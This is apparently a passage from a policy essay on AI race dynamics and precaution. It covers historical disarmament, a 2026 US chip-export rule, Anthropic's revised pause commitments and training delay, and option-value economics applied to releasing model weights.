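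AI training has some of the same features. A run that occupies thousands of chips for months is hard to hide, but a finished model fits on a few disks, and an outsider looking at the building can't tell what the model can do. An agreement that covers training before a dangerous model exists would therefore be easier to check than one that relies on counting such models afterwards.

### Two countries that turned back

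The United States had been developing biological weapons for more than twenty-five years when President Nixon renounced them on November 25, 1969, and limited American research to defence. Over the next few years, it destroyed its stockpile and converted much of Fort Detrick, the main research site, to cancer research. According to Jonathan Tucker's *A Farewell to Germs* (2002), officials who reviewed the programme before the decision concluded that the weapons were unreliable and that nuclear weapons already deterred an attack. They also had reason to discourage a cheap weapon that poorer countries might copy.

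Nixon acted without waiting for a treaty or inspections. In the terms of the game above, the United States had so little to gain from racing alone that it could hold back whatever its rivals did. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly expanded its own programme, which Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged in 1992. The United States kept to its decision throughout that time.

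South Africa went further and dismantled finished weapons, six atomic bombs it had built during the apartheid era. F. W. de Klerk, who became president in 1989, ordered an end to the programme, and South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. De Klerk didn't reveal the bombs publicly until March 1993. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency had to work out whether South Africa had declared all its bomb material, which was harder because officials had destroyed many of the records. The government let them visit almost anywhere they asked, and they found no sign of hidden weapons. South Africa kept its highly enriched uranium, so its disarmament was not total in Ritchie's sense.

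By then, South Africa had lost its main reason for having the bombs. Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the Cold War was ending, and the government wanted to end its isolation. These cases show that large investments and powerful institutions don't make a race permanent. But neither country expected a close rival to win if it quit. A government that believes advanced AI will decide the balance of power would find leaving much harder, and whether it leaves might depend more on a change in that belief than on how much money it has spent.

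Saunders thinks it unrealistic to expect an AI company to shut down. The company could instead change its work, as Fort Detrick did, by moving staff from making models more capable to building products and making existing models more reliable. That would keep its data centres in use and give its employees less reason to resist.

### Does talk of a race create one?

Western politicians and AI executives often say the United States and China are racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at nearly everything. Many researchers disagree with them about what follows from such a race, and some doubt that it exists in that form.

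*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a superintelligence would give a state so much power that its rivals would never let it finish building one. They would spy on the project, disrupt it with cyberattacks and, if necessary, bomb its data centres. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and compares it to nuclear deterrence. It argues that a secret national project like the one that built the atomic bomb would be pointless, because it would provoke rivals to attack and stop it.

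In the game, this threat penalises racing alone, which is what two countries trapped in a race need. But each side would have to notice a dangerous project in time, agree on what counts as one, and be sure that its sabotage would work. The threat could slow a race, but it would also give a government that feared attack reason to hide or bury its data centres, which would make any agreement harder to verify.

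In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the case for racing to build superintelligence undermines itself. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage, a rival facing defeat might start a war to prevent it. A rushed project could also lose control of the system, and a successful one would put so much power in a few hands that it could endanger democracy at home. They conclude that two rival countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would hold back if it were confident that the other would too.

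That conclusion depends on how governments rank the outcomes. If leaders in Washington or Beijing think the risk of losing control is small, they may prefer winning alone to mutual restraint, and trusting the other side won't be enough to make them hold back. The sunk-cost calculation adds urgency, because even if Katzke and Futerman are right about the game the countries started with, several more years of building data centres might change it.

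In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh objects that there is little evidence the Chinese government had committed to a race for superintelligence, and describes its policy as more concerned with using AI across the economy. Western companies and officials had nevertheless used the supposed race to argue against regulation and for faster development. Ó hÉigeartaigh warns that such talk could start a real race by convincing Beijing that it has to compete.

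A false belief about a rival can drive an arms build-up. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on a "missile gap" that supposedly favoured the Soviet Union. Within a year, satellite photographs showed that the Soviets had only a handful of long-range missiles and that the Americans were ahead. The United States still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviets eventually built more than that.

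The objection was stronger in early 2025 than it is now. That September, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said publicly that the company was working towards artificial superintelligence. Chinese developers have since stayed close behind American ones, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the gap at 6 to 12 months. This shows that Chinese companies are competing, but not that their government has based its strategy on winning. It is also consistent with Ó hÉigeartaigh's prediction that race rhetoric would bring about more of a race. Even when rivals are close, leaders can choose whether to describe the contest as one that somebody must win.

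### The chip rule of November 2026

The US escalated its AI race with China in November, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced AI chips located in other countries (BIS, 2026). BIS already restricted sales of these chips to China. The announcement's title referred to "American Super Intelligence Technology".

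The rule took effect on November 19. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence or face restrictions on future supplies. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies operating there.

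China responded within a day of the announcement. Its foreign ministry accused Washington of economic coercion, as Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports. Its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, though Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that it still hoped to settle the matter through consultation. Only two months earlier, during a state visit, the White House had announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

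The department can easily reverse the rule. The same document formally repeals most of a much broader chip rule from January 2025, which the government had stopped enforcing within months. Chinese reactions may last longer. If Chinese companies switch to domestic chips and pay for new factories to make them, some won't switch back when the US changes its policy. The world would then have more sources of AI chips, which Scher and colleagues expect would make an agreement harder to verify.

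Supporters can reply that the chip rule lengthens the American lead, which gives the leader time to take more precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* partly supports them, but in its model the leader's safety level is its lead over the closest rival divided by the enmity between teams. If the rule widened the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 and raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.75, the safety level would stay at 0.4. The rule also does nothing about competition among American companies. They are often closer to each other than to any Chinese rival, so an American lead gives them time for caution only if they use it together.

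### Anthropic's promise to pause

Companies can commit in advance to limits on their own AI development. In September 2023 Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards it would need before training or releasing more dangerous models. It committed to pause if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time, but dropped that commitment in February 2026.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic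 (2026) also pointed to slow government action, tests that could no longer show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and security standards that no company could meet alone.

The new policy still promises a delay in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is about to have one. It will then hold back until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, and it will delay until its own are at least as good. These conditions match the two situations in which restraint is viable in the models above, a wide gap and a trustworthy rival. They don't cover a close race among careless competitors, where a pause would hurt the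 company most and the danger would probably be greatest.

The old promise was weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it always had an escape clause. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened the exception to include any competitor that was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic hadn't corrected the widespread impression that the promise was binding, and some people lost trust in the company when it changed the policy.

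But Williams and Freund argue that even with the escape clause, breaking the promise would have drawn public scrutiny and perhaps regulators, while keeping it would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the danger seriously. A report in which Anthropic admits to high risk and justifies going ahead is unlikely to have the same effect. Williams and Freund also worry that the 11 other companies that had adopted similar frameworks could now follow Anthropic and weaken theirs.

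On balance, Williams and Freund prefer the new policy because in it Anthropic is honest about what it would do. They note that the old one gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since the admission could trigger a costly pause. This is a serious defect in any promise when the company that makes it also decides when it applies. An outside judge would have fixed the defect without giving up the promise, though Anthropic says that few organisations could do this. Anthropic has also kept changing the new policy, revising it three more times by the end of May.

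In July 2026, 1,386 employees of the leading AI companies wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* that each company and country faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on the tools for slowing down together.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Nine months after dropping the promise, Anthropic did slow part of its work. It put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, that is, how reliably the model does what its developers intend. Amodei (2026) revealed the delay on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but argues that developers need to go slowly enough to be safe. According to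 *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

When Anthropic trains a model that advances the state of the art, it will also try waiting 14 days before using that model in research to make future models more capable. The wait is meant to slow a feedback loop in which each model helps build the next. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days.

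The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's research would continue while the training run is delayed (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The group considers this figure a slight underestimate. The table gives its estimates for the waiting periods, assuming developers applied them throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research.

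| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Gould and Bostock (2026) got similar results for superintelligence in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They estimate that the shorter wait would delay it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. They explain that researchers would keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Their calculation uses the AI Futures Project's own model of AI progress, so the agreement between the two results is little evidence that the model is right. Lifland says the uncertainty is high.

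Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is consistent with Lifland's estimate, because Amodei was describing the harm to Anthropic's position and Lifland the benefit to everyone else. If both are right, a company that slows down alone can lose a large part of its lead and give the world a few extra days. According to *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), the same sacrifice would achieve more if competitors matched it, which is why Lifland wants an international agreement and OpenAI's Pachocki has proposed common limits.

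The delay shows that a leading company can exercise some restraint. Anthropic announced it less than two weeks after its shares began trading, when it had good reason to reassure investors. It is harder to judge how much the company gave up. A reader commenting on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and moved its computers to the next stage of work, as it would have done anyway. Another reader pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which would be a real sacrifice.

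Competitors can't tell from outside whether a company has really stopped a training run, and they have little reason to slow down in return for a pause they can't confirm. Anthropic has begun working with independent evaluators who have roughly the same access as its employees, and Amodei wants the law to require such evaluators at every leading developer. With that access, evaluators could check whether a company had paused and tell its rivals without revealing how it trains its models.

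## Why should a choice that cannot be undone need more caution?

A developer that delays a release gives up some benefit now so that it can decide later, when it knows more. Economists studying forests and undeveloped land worked out what that exchange is worth in the 1970s.

Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, examined a plan to build a ring road around Paris through public forests. Planners who don't know how much people will come to value a forest might average the possible values and build the road if it is worth more. Henry proved that planners who do this choose the irreversible option too often, even if they are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about the average result and not how much results could vary. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, reached much the same conclusion.

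Planners who rely on the average are in effect assuming that they will never learn anything more. In ten years they can find out how much people value the forest, but they can use that knowledge to choose only if the forest is still standing.

### The value of deciding later

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the calculation for the simplest case, with two periods and a step that someone either takes or doesn't. Let *θ* stand for something not yet known, such as whether a model is dangerous. *B*(1, *θ*) is the benefit in the second period if someone has taken the step by then, and *B*(0, *θ*) is the benefit if nobody has. E[ ] means the average over the possible values of *θ*, weighted by probability, and max{ } means the larger of two amounts.

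Someone who holds back at first and then learns *θ* can pick whichever option has turned out better. Someone who holds back and learns nothing has to pick the option that is better on average. Option value is the difference between what these two people can expect:

option value = E[max{*B*(0, *θ*), *B*(1, *θ*)}] − max{E[*B*(0, *θ*)], E[*B*(1, *θ*)]}

The value of learning *θ* can't be negative, because a person can always ignore what they learn and do what they would have done anyway. It is zero if nothing they could learn would change their decision. The formula doesn't assume that anyone dislikes risk. Many economists call this value "quasi-option value" to distinguish it from an older idea, the amount people would pay to keep the chance of visiting a wilderness they may never see. That amount depends on attitudes to risk and can be negative.

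The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists three conditions in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more. Fisher explains that the last condition matters because postponing a decision is useful only if people learn more in the meantime, and what they learn is useful only if they can still choose.

### A release worth waiting for

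Suppose a developer is deciding whether to publish the weights of a finished model. There is a 95 percent chance that the model is safe, in which case releasing it is worth 100 to society, including 10 in the first year. If the model is dangerous, releasing it causes a loss of 1,000. Not releasing it is worth 0.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Publish permanently now | 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 | 45 |
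| Wait a year, learn the truth, publish only if safe | 0.95 × 90 | 85.5 |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, publish anyway | 0.95 × 90 − 0.05 × 1,000 | 35.5 |
| Release now, withdraw after a loss of 50 if dangerous | 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 50 | 92.5 |

Publishing now has an expected value of 45, so it would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. But waiting a year and learning the truth is worth 85.5, nearly twice as much. The option value is 85.5 − 35.5, or 50, which is the expected loss the developer avoids by finding out in time. Waiting also gives up 9.5 in expected first-year benefits, so the net gain is 40.5. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) gives the same rule for businesses deciding whether to build a factory. They should build only when they would lose more by waiting than they expect to gain from new information.

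The last row of the table describes the same model, with the same 5 percent chance of being dangerous. If the developer were determined to keep it available whatever happened, that release would also be worth 45. The other 47.5 of its value comes entirely from being able to withdraw the model. That ability also changes the decision, because it makes releasing the model immediately better than waiting.

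The same calculation shows how much risk a developer should accept. Let *q* be the probability that the model is dangerous. A permanent release has a positive expected value if *q* is below about 9 percent, but waiting a year to find out whether the model is dangerous is better than releasing it now if *q* is above about 1 percent. If the developer can withdraw the model after a loss of 50, it should release immediately unless *q* is above about 17 percent. Making the release permanent therefore lowers the maximum risk at which the developer should release immediately from about 17 percent to about 1 percent.

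The developer could reasonably wait longer than a year. If a safe model would bring benefits of 10 a year, each extra year of delay loses another 9.5, and waiting up to five years to learn whether the model is safe is still better than publishing it now. This assumes that nobody else releases a similar model in the meantime.

Option value can also be a reason not to abandon a model. If the harm from a dangerous release were 10,000 instead of 1,000, publishing without learning more would have an expected value of −405, so a developer that had to decide today would not publish. Waiting to learn whether the release is dangerous would still have an expected value of 85.5. The developer is only comparing averages, so this reasoning doesn't require maximin or any special fear of the worst case.

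### Tests that make mistakes

No developer will learn the whole truth about a model in a year. Suppose instead that its tests catch 80 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flag 10 percent of safe ones, and that it publishes only models that pass. Waiting is then worth 0.95 × 0.9 × 90 − 0.05 × 0.2 × 1,000, or about 67. That is less than the 85.5 with full knowledge but well above the 45 from publishing now. A model that passes has about a 1.2 percent chance of being dangerous, down from 5 percent before testing.

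With the same rate of false alarms, the tests would need to catch only about 36 percent of dangerous models to justify the wait. This low threshold matters because tests of an open-weight model can miss what fine-tuning later brings out. A test that misses half of the dangerous models is a poor guarantee of safety, but the developer still has good reason to postpone a permanent release until it has run the test.

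False alarms can cancel the benefit of waiting. If the tests caught 80 percent of dangerous models but also flagged more than about 36 percent of safe ones, the developer would do better to publish immediately. Kaivanto argues in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* that AI regulators have to count the full loss from wrongly keeping a safe innovation from the public. In this example, that loss is 90 for every safe model that fails the test.

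Even accurate tests are also worthless if the developer will publish regardless of the results. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, makes this point with a planner who is paving farmland for highways. The prospect of better information leads the planner to pave less at first, but only if that information could change how much to pave later.

### When expecting to learn doesn't call for restraint

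Epstein proved that the basic result always holds for an all-or-nothing choice. If it is best to hold back when you expect to learn a little, it is also best when you expect to learn more. The result also holds for some partial choices, including the planner's.

The argument for extra caution can fail when people use something up gradually. Epstein considers a person who divides a fixed sum between spending now and saving, and who will later learn more about what the savings will earn. The prospect of better information has two opposing effects. It is a reason to save more, because money already spent can't be reallocated once the information arrives. It is also a reason to spend more now, because the person can expect to be better off later. Which effect is larger depends on relative risk aversion, a measure of how strongly people dislike risks that are in proportion to their wealth. In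 Epstein's model, people save more if it is below 1 and less if it is above 1.

*Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) found a similar condition for harms that build up with use, such as those from carbon dioxide or asbestos. In its model, people use a product in two periods, and part of what they use in the first still does harm in the second. Between the two periods, scientists may discover how harmful the product is. The condition determines whether the prospect of that discovery justifies using less in the first period.

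The answer depends on *v*(*c*), the value people place on consuming an amount *c*. Absolute risk aversion, *A* = −*v*″/*v*′, measures how much people dislike risk. Absolute prudence, *P* = −*v*‴/*v*″, measures how much more they save when the future becomes riskier. For small risks, and for risks with only two possible outcomes, expecting to learn more justifies using less now only if *P* is greater than 2*A*. With economists' most common formulas for *v*, this again means a relative risk aversion below 1. Gollier and colleagues report estimates of relative risk aversion ranging from 0.1 to 100, so the condition may not hold.

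Their simulations also show the added effect of irreversibility. With a relative risk aversion of 0.5, the prospect of good information cut early use from 10 to 4. When people also could not remove the accumulated product faster than it decayed naturally, early use fell below 2. With a relative risk aversion of 2, the prospect of learning increased early use if there was no such limit. With the limit, the two effects opposed each other, and early use could rise or fall.

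Economists disagree about how much these exceptions weaken the result. Gollier and Treich write that, because of these other effects, preserving flexibility under uncertainty has "a weak economic basis" as a general prescription. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that the result holds more widely than economists generally recognise, but agrees that it fails when people are very unwilling to accept less now in return for more later.

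Publishing a model's weights is close to the all-or-nothing case, so the exceptions hardly weaken the argument for waiting before publishing. They matter more for gradual steps, such as handing over more and more of an economy's work to AI. Even for those steps, the exceptions affect only whether the prospect of learning more is an extra reason for restraint. If the expected harm is already greater than the benefit, that is reason enough to hold back, whatever one's attitude to risk.

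### Learning by waiting and learning by use

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models a gradual step that may be impossible to undo. In the model, each sector of an economy can switch from an old technology to one that improves faster, such as generative AI. If the new technology turns out to have disastrous uses, the sectors that have adopted it will want to switch back, but some will be unable to. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools could find it impossible to remove chatbots even after it became clear that chatbots harmed learning.

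A sector should adopt the technology when its extra output is greater than the expected loss from a disaster. That loss is *µ* × *λ* × *η* × *D*, where *µ* is the current probability that the technology is disastrous, *λ* is the rate at which a disaster would arrive if it is, *η* is the chance that the sector can't switch back, and *D* is the damage and lost output if the sector is stuck. In this model, the only reason for caution is that a sector may be unable to switch back. If every sector could, *η* and the expected loss would be zero, and each sector should adopt the technology as soon as it was more productive.

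Each year without a disaster lowers the probability that one is coming, so adoption should start slowly and speed up. In one example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20 percent starting probability, an average wait of 20 years if a disaster is coming, and a 50 percent chance of being unable to reverse adoption. The probability then falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without a disaster and 3 percent after 40. The best adoption path takes about 40 years to reach every sector if the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8 points.

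In the model, a better technology should spread more slowly for two reasons. One is the assumption that a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it. The other is that when growth is fast, most of the benefit lies far in the future, so a short delay loses little of it.

Companies would adopt the technology faster than this if left alone, because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use, or keeping it out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen. They say the right values for their model are hugely uncertain, so the figures of 40 and 60 years are only illustrations.

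Their result also depends on the assumption that people learn as time passes, regardless of how many sectors have adopted the technology. Arrow and Fisher had made the same assumption, which Fisher and Hanemann (1985) call "independent learning" in *Quasi-Option Value*. The assumption is reasonable if researchers can discover the dangers in a laboratory, but some dangers may appear only when people use the technology.

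*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) compares the two ways of learning. In its model, a planner chooses how widely to adopt AI in each of two periods. When people learn by use, wider adoption in the first period makes them more likely to discover any harm. Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 10 in each period, a harmful AI also does damage of 40 in each period, and the planner values the second period at 90 percent of the first. The table shows the best level of adoption in the first period, calculated from Gans's payoffs because the draft's formula for partial adoption contains an algebraic error.

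| Chance that AI is harmful | No learning | Learning by use, reversible | Learning by use, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 69% |
| 27% | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| 35% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

If the chance of harm is 35 percent, the planner expects to lose 4 in the first period. But there is a 65 percent chance that AI will prove harmless and bring another 10 in the second period, and that prospect is worth 5.85 in advance. The experiment is therefore worthwhile if the planner can abandon a harmful AI. If not, the harm would continue after the planner discovered it.

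Even when adoption is irreversible, a planner should sometimes adopt more AI than they would without learning. At 20 percent, the planner should cut back from full adoption to 69 percent. But at 27 percent, a planner who would otherwise adopt no AI should try it in just under half the economy, because what they learn is worth the risk of being stuck with it there.

The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because their conclusions suit different harms. Gans points out that laboratory tests can find direct effects but may miss how people change their behaviour, such as how students respond when AI can do their homework. People probably have to learn about that kind of harm through use. But if the danger is that a model will help someone start an epidemic, learning through use could mean waiting for an epidemic to happen. Laboratory tests are much better for that kind of harm, even if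 they miss a good deal.

A developer can combine the two by hosting a model for a year and publishing its weights only if nothing goes wrong. In the earlier example, this staged release is worth 92.5, because the public gets the first year's benefit and the developer can still stop. If a year of closed testing would also reveal whether the model is dangerous, hosting first is better as long as a dangerous model does less than 190 of harm before the developer withdraws it. But a year of hosting won't show what people could do with the weights themselves. To learn that before publishing, the developer would have to fine-tune the model for harmful uses in its own laboratory, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

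### How much to pay for an open option

Sunstein bases his precautionary principle for irreversible harms on option value, the value of being able to choose later. He calls what regulators give up to keep a choice open an "irreversibility premium", and compares regulators to an investor who buys land containing gold that is too expensive to mine today. The investor may never mine the gold, but has the right to do so if costs fall. Keeping a choice open can likewise be worth what regulators give up, even if they never use the option.

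Waiting can mean giving up something other than money. In the example of the model release, society loses 9.5 in benefits by waiting a year. If the tests were perfect, it could spend up to 40.5 more on running them before publishing immediately became the better choice. With tests that catch 80 percent of dangerous models and flag 10 percent of safe ones, it could spend up to about 22 more.

Sunstein sums up the precautionary attitude to climate change as "act, then learn", because governments that wait for certainty before cutting emissions may find that the damage is already permanent. With an AI release, the same reasoning favours learning before acting, because the release is the step that cannot be undone. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, describes the premium as what people pay to freeze the status quo while new information comes in. This fits a release of weights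 better than it fits the climate, because withholding a model keeps it unpublished, while the climate keeps changing as governments study it.

He also sets limits on the principle. Every loss is irreversible in a trivial sense, because nobody can get time back. If a government delays drilling for oil in Alaska by five years, people permanently lose the use of that oil during those years. A regulator therefore can't justify a delay just by calling a release permanent, since the delay also causes permanent losses. The regulator has to say what people might learn by waiting and what they would then do differently. The premium can also be too high for the information that waiting would provide.

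Apart from option value, Sunstein says people care about irreversible losses because some things, such as a species, are different in kind from anything that might replace them. This doesn't make them infinitely valuable or, in his view, call for any particular premium, but it should affect how people think about the loss. The 1,000 in the example could stand for damaged property, which insurers can pay to replace, or for deaths. The arithmetic would be the same, but a regulator would have good reason to treat the two cases differently.

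## Should precaution attach to the step or to the final catastrophe?

A developer can calculate the value of waiting only if it can estimate how likely its model is to be dangerous. Regulators often have no estimate they trust, but they still have to choose between restricting the step itself and acting only on signs that a catastrophe is coming.

A step is usually easier to police than the final catastrophe. A company releases a model's weights under its own name and at a known time, and anyone can verify the release. An engineered epidemic might begin years later, started by someone unknown to regulators in a place nobody monitors. By then regulators could no longer block the release, and fining the developer would achieve little because no company could pay for the damage.

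Some steps are harder to see. A criminal who releases a self-copying agent won't announce it, and a country can enter an arms race so gradually, through many budgets and speeches, that nobody can say when it did.

Timing is also a problem, as the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people could change it easily but can't foresee the harm it will do. Once they see the harm, so much else depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Scholars now call this Collingridge's dilemma. One of his examples is a British royal commission of the early 1900s, which thought the worst problem with motor cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

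Cars took decades to become hard to control, so governments had many chances to act late but still usefully. A developer that publishes weights loses most of its control within days, and for months afterwards people keep discovering what the model can do. This leaves almost no time when people know a good deal about the model and can still easily change course. But a regulator at least knows that the easy chance to act ends once the weights are published.

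### When to plan for the worst case

A regulator who acts before the upload knows little, which is the situation maximin is meant for. But the rule is too extreme to use on its own. In the earlier release example, publishing a dangerous model meant a loss of 1,000, while withholding it was worth 0. A regulator following maximin would withhold the model even if the chance of danger were one in a billion instead of 5 percent. Testing wouldn't change the decision either. Some dangerous models pass even good tests, so the worst outcome of testing and then publishing is still a loss of 1,000.

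The philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2006), in *A Core Precautionary Principle*, therefore limits maximin to cases that meet three conditions, which he takes from John Rawls's theory of justice:

1. Nobody can attach reliable probabilities to the outcomes.
2. The people choosing care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options have worst cases that those people can't accept.

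Gardiner also requires the worst case to be realistic. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster observes that scholars of the precautionary principle disagree about a great deal but all seem to accept this requirement.

*There is no core to precaution*, a reply to Gardiner, argues that no single decision rule can capture precaution and that a handful of different practices from navigation do it better. This is a reasonable objection to defining precaution as maximin, but the conditions for applying maximin are still a useful check on whether it makes sense to plan for the worst case.

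The table applies them to the four steps.

| Step | Unreliable probabilities? | Little to gain beyond the cautious option? | Unacceptable worst case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing weights | Yes for the most capable models | Partly, if hosting meets most needs | Yes, if the model could help cause an epidemic |
| Publishing a method | Often | Only if defenders can manage without it | Depends on the subject |
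| Letting a self-copying agent spread | Yes | Yes | Probably not with today's small models |
| Committing to a race | Yes | Not for a government that fears losing | Yes, but restraint may not prevent it |

The cautious alternative to releasing weights is usually to host the model, so the only gain to consider is what people get from having the file itself. That gain is large for a hospital that can't send patient records to an outside company, or for a researcher who needs to study the model's internals, but smaller for someone who wants help writing emails. Häggström (2025) writes in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* that no reliable estimates exist of the chance that a new AI model will cause a catastrophe. That is true of the most capable models, but nobody needs a precise estimate for a small translation model. So the conditions fit a few leading models much better than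 they fit open release in general.

For published methods, the answer depends on what defenders need. Defenders dealing with the cryptographic weaknesses of 2026 could manage without the method, but people watching for dangerous bird flu wanted the details.

Nobody has a legitimate use for an agent that spreads beyond its owner's control, and researchers can study one on an isolated network. But the people most likely to release such an agent on purpose won't follow a precautionary rule, so it would mainly affect developers and researchers who might release one by accident.

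Maximin gives a perverse result for arms races. In the earlier game, a country that holds back gets 0 at worst, and a country that races gets 2 at worst. If both follow maximin, both race, and each gets 2 instead of the 4 it would get if both held back. Adding a possible catastrophe to the game doesn't necessarily help, because a country that holds back alone may suffer the same catastrophe when its rival's system goes wrong. The argument for maximin works only once each country has some assurance that the other will hold back too.

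*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for focusing on the worst case. People may lack precise probabilities and decide to assume unfavourable ones, or they may give bad outcomes extra weight even when they know the probabilities. Better forecasting would weaken the case for caution only for people with the first reason.

### The chain from step to catastrophe

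Uploading a file hurts nobody by itself. Someone who wants to use maximin against the upload has to describe a believable path from the file to the catastrophe. For a model that might help with a biological attack, the path could have four links:

- *A*: people can get dangerous help from the model, perhaps after fine-tuning it.
- *U*: someone who wants to cause mass harm uses it for that purpose.
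- *W*: the attempt produces a working weapon.
- *C*: defences fail and the attack becomes a catastrophe.

If the developer releases the model, the probability of a catastrophe by this path is

*P*(*A*) × *P*(*U* | *A*) × *P*(*W* | *A*, *U*) × *P*(*C* | *A*, *U*, *W*)

where the bar means "given that". No single organisation knows enough to fill in all four numbers. The developer can estimate the first by fine-tuning the model for harm in its own laboratory. Intelligence agencies know most about who might use it. To estimate the chance of a working weapon, biologists have to judge how much of the difficulty lies in materials and practical skill, which a model can't supply. Health officials know best how quickly they could contain an outbreak.

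Suppose these people settle on 30, 30, 10 and 10 percent. The product is 0.09 percent. If each figure could be three times too high or too low, the answer could be anywhere from about 0.001 percent to 7 percent. If the four errors are independent, they would partly cancel out, and the likely range would narrow to about 0.01 to 0.8 percent. That is still an eighty-fold difference, so even fairly modest disagreements about each link make the overall probability unreliable.

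The calculation can also mislead. Each probability has to assume that the earlier links have already happened. A group that has found a capable model and learned to use it is probably better organised than the average group, so it is more likely to succeed in making a weapon. A long list of links makes almost anything look unlikely, especially if the analyst forgets that many people can try over many years, and that the same model might also cause harm by other paths. On the other hand, the release accounts only for the marginal risk, *P*(*C* | release) − *P*(*C* | no release), which may be small if others will soon publish something similar.

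A regulator often doesn't need to estimate the probability of every link in the chain leading to catastrophe. If one link's probability is clearly close to zero, the path isn't credible, however uncertain the others are. For example, a small translation model can't give useful help with a weapon, so nobody has to estimate how many terrorists might download it.

Where precaution should attach also depends on which links people can still break after the step. A published attack on a cipher does little harm if everyone has already replaced the cipher, so defenders can break that chain late. For a model that helps with pathogens, breaking the later links depends on vaccines and laboratory security, which governments can't improve quickly. Precaution should attach to the last link that someone can reliably break, which for a dangerous open-weight model is usually the upload.

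Where the evidence is weakest depends on the step. Researchers have measured how fast a self-copying agent can spread on networks they built, but not how many suitable machines it would find on the internet. There is good historical evidence that rivals in a race react to each other. Much less is known about whether they would cut safety work so far that they lost control of an AI system, and whether anyone could regain control afterwards.

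### A rule that forbids everything

If precaution applies to every step that could possibly lead to catastrophe, it applies to almost any action. For example, a university that teaches statistics trains some of the people who may build dangerous AI.

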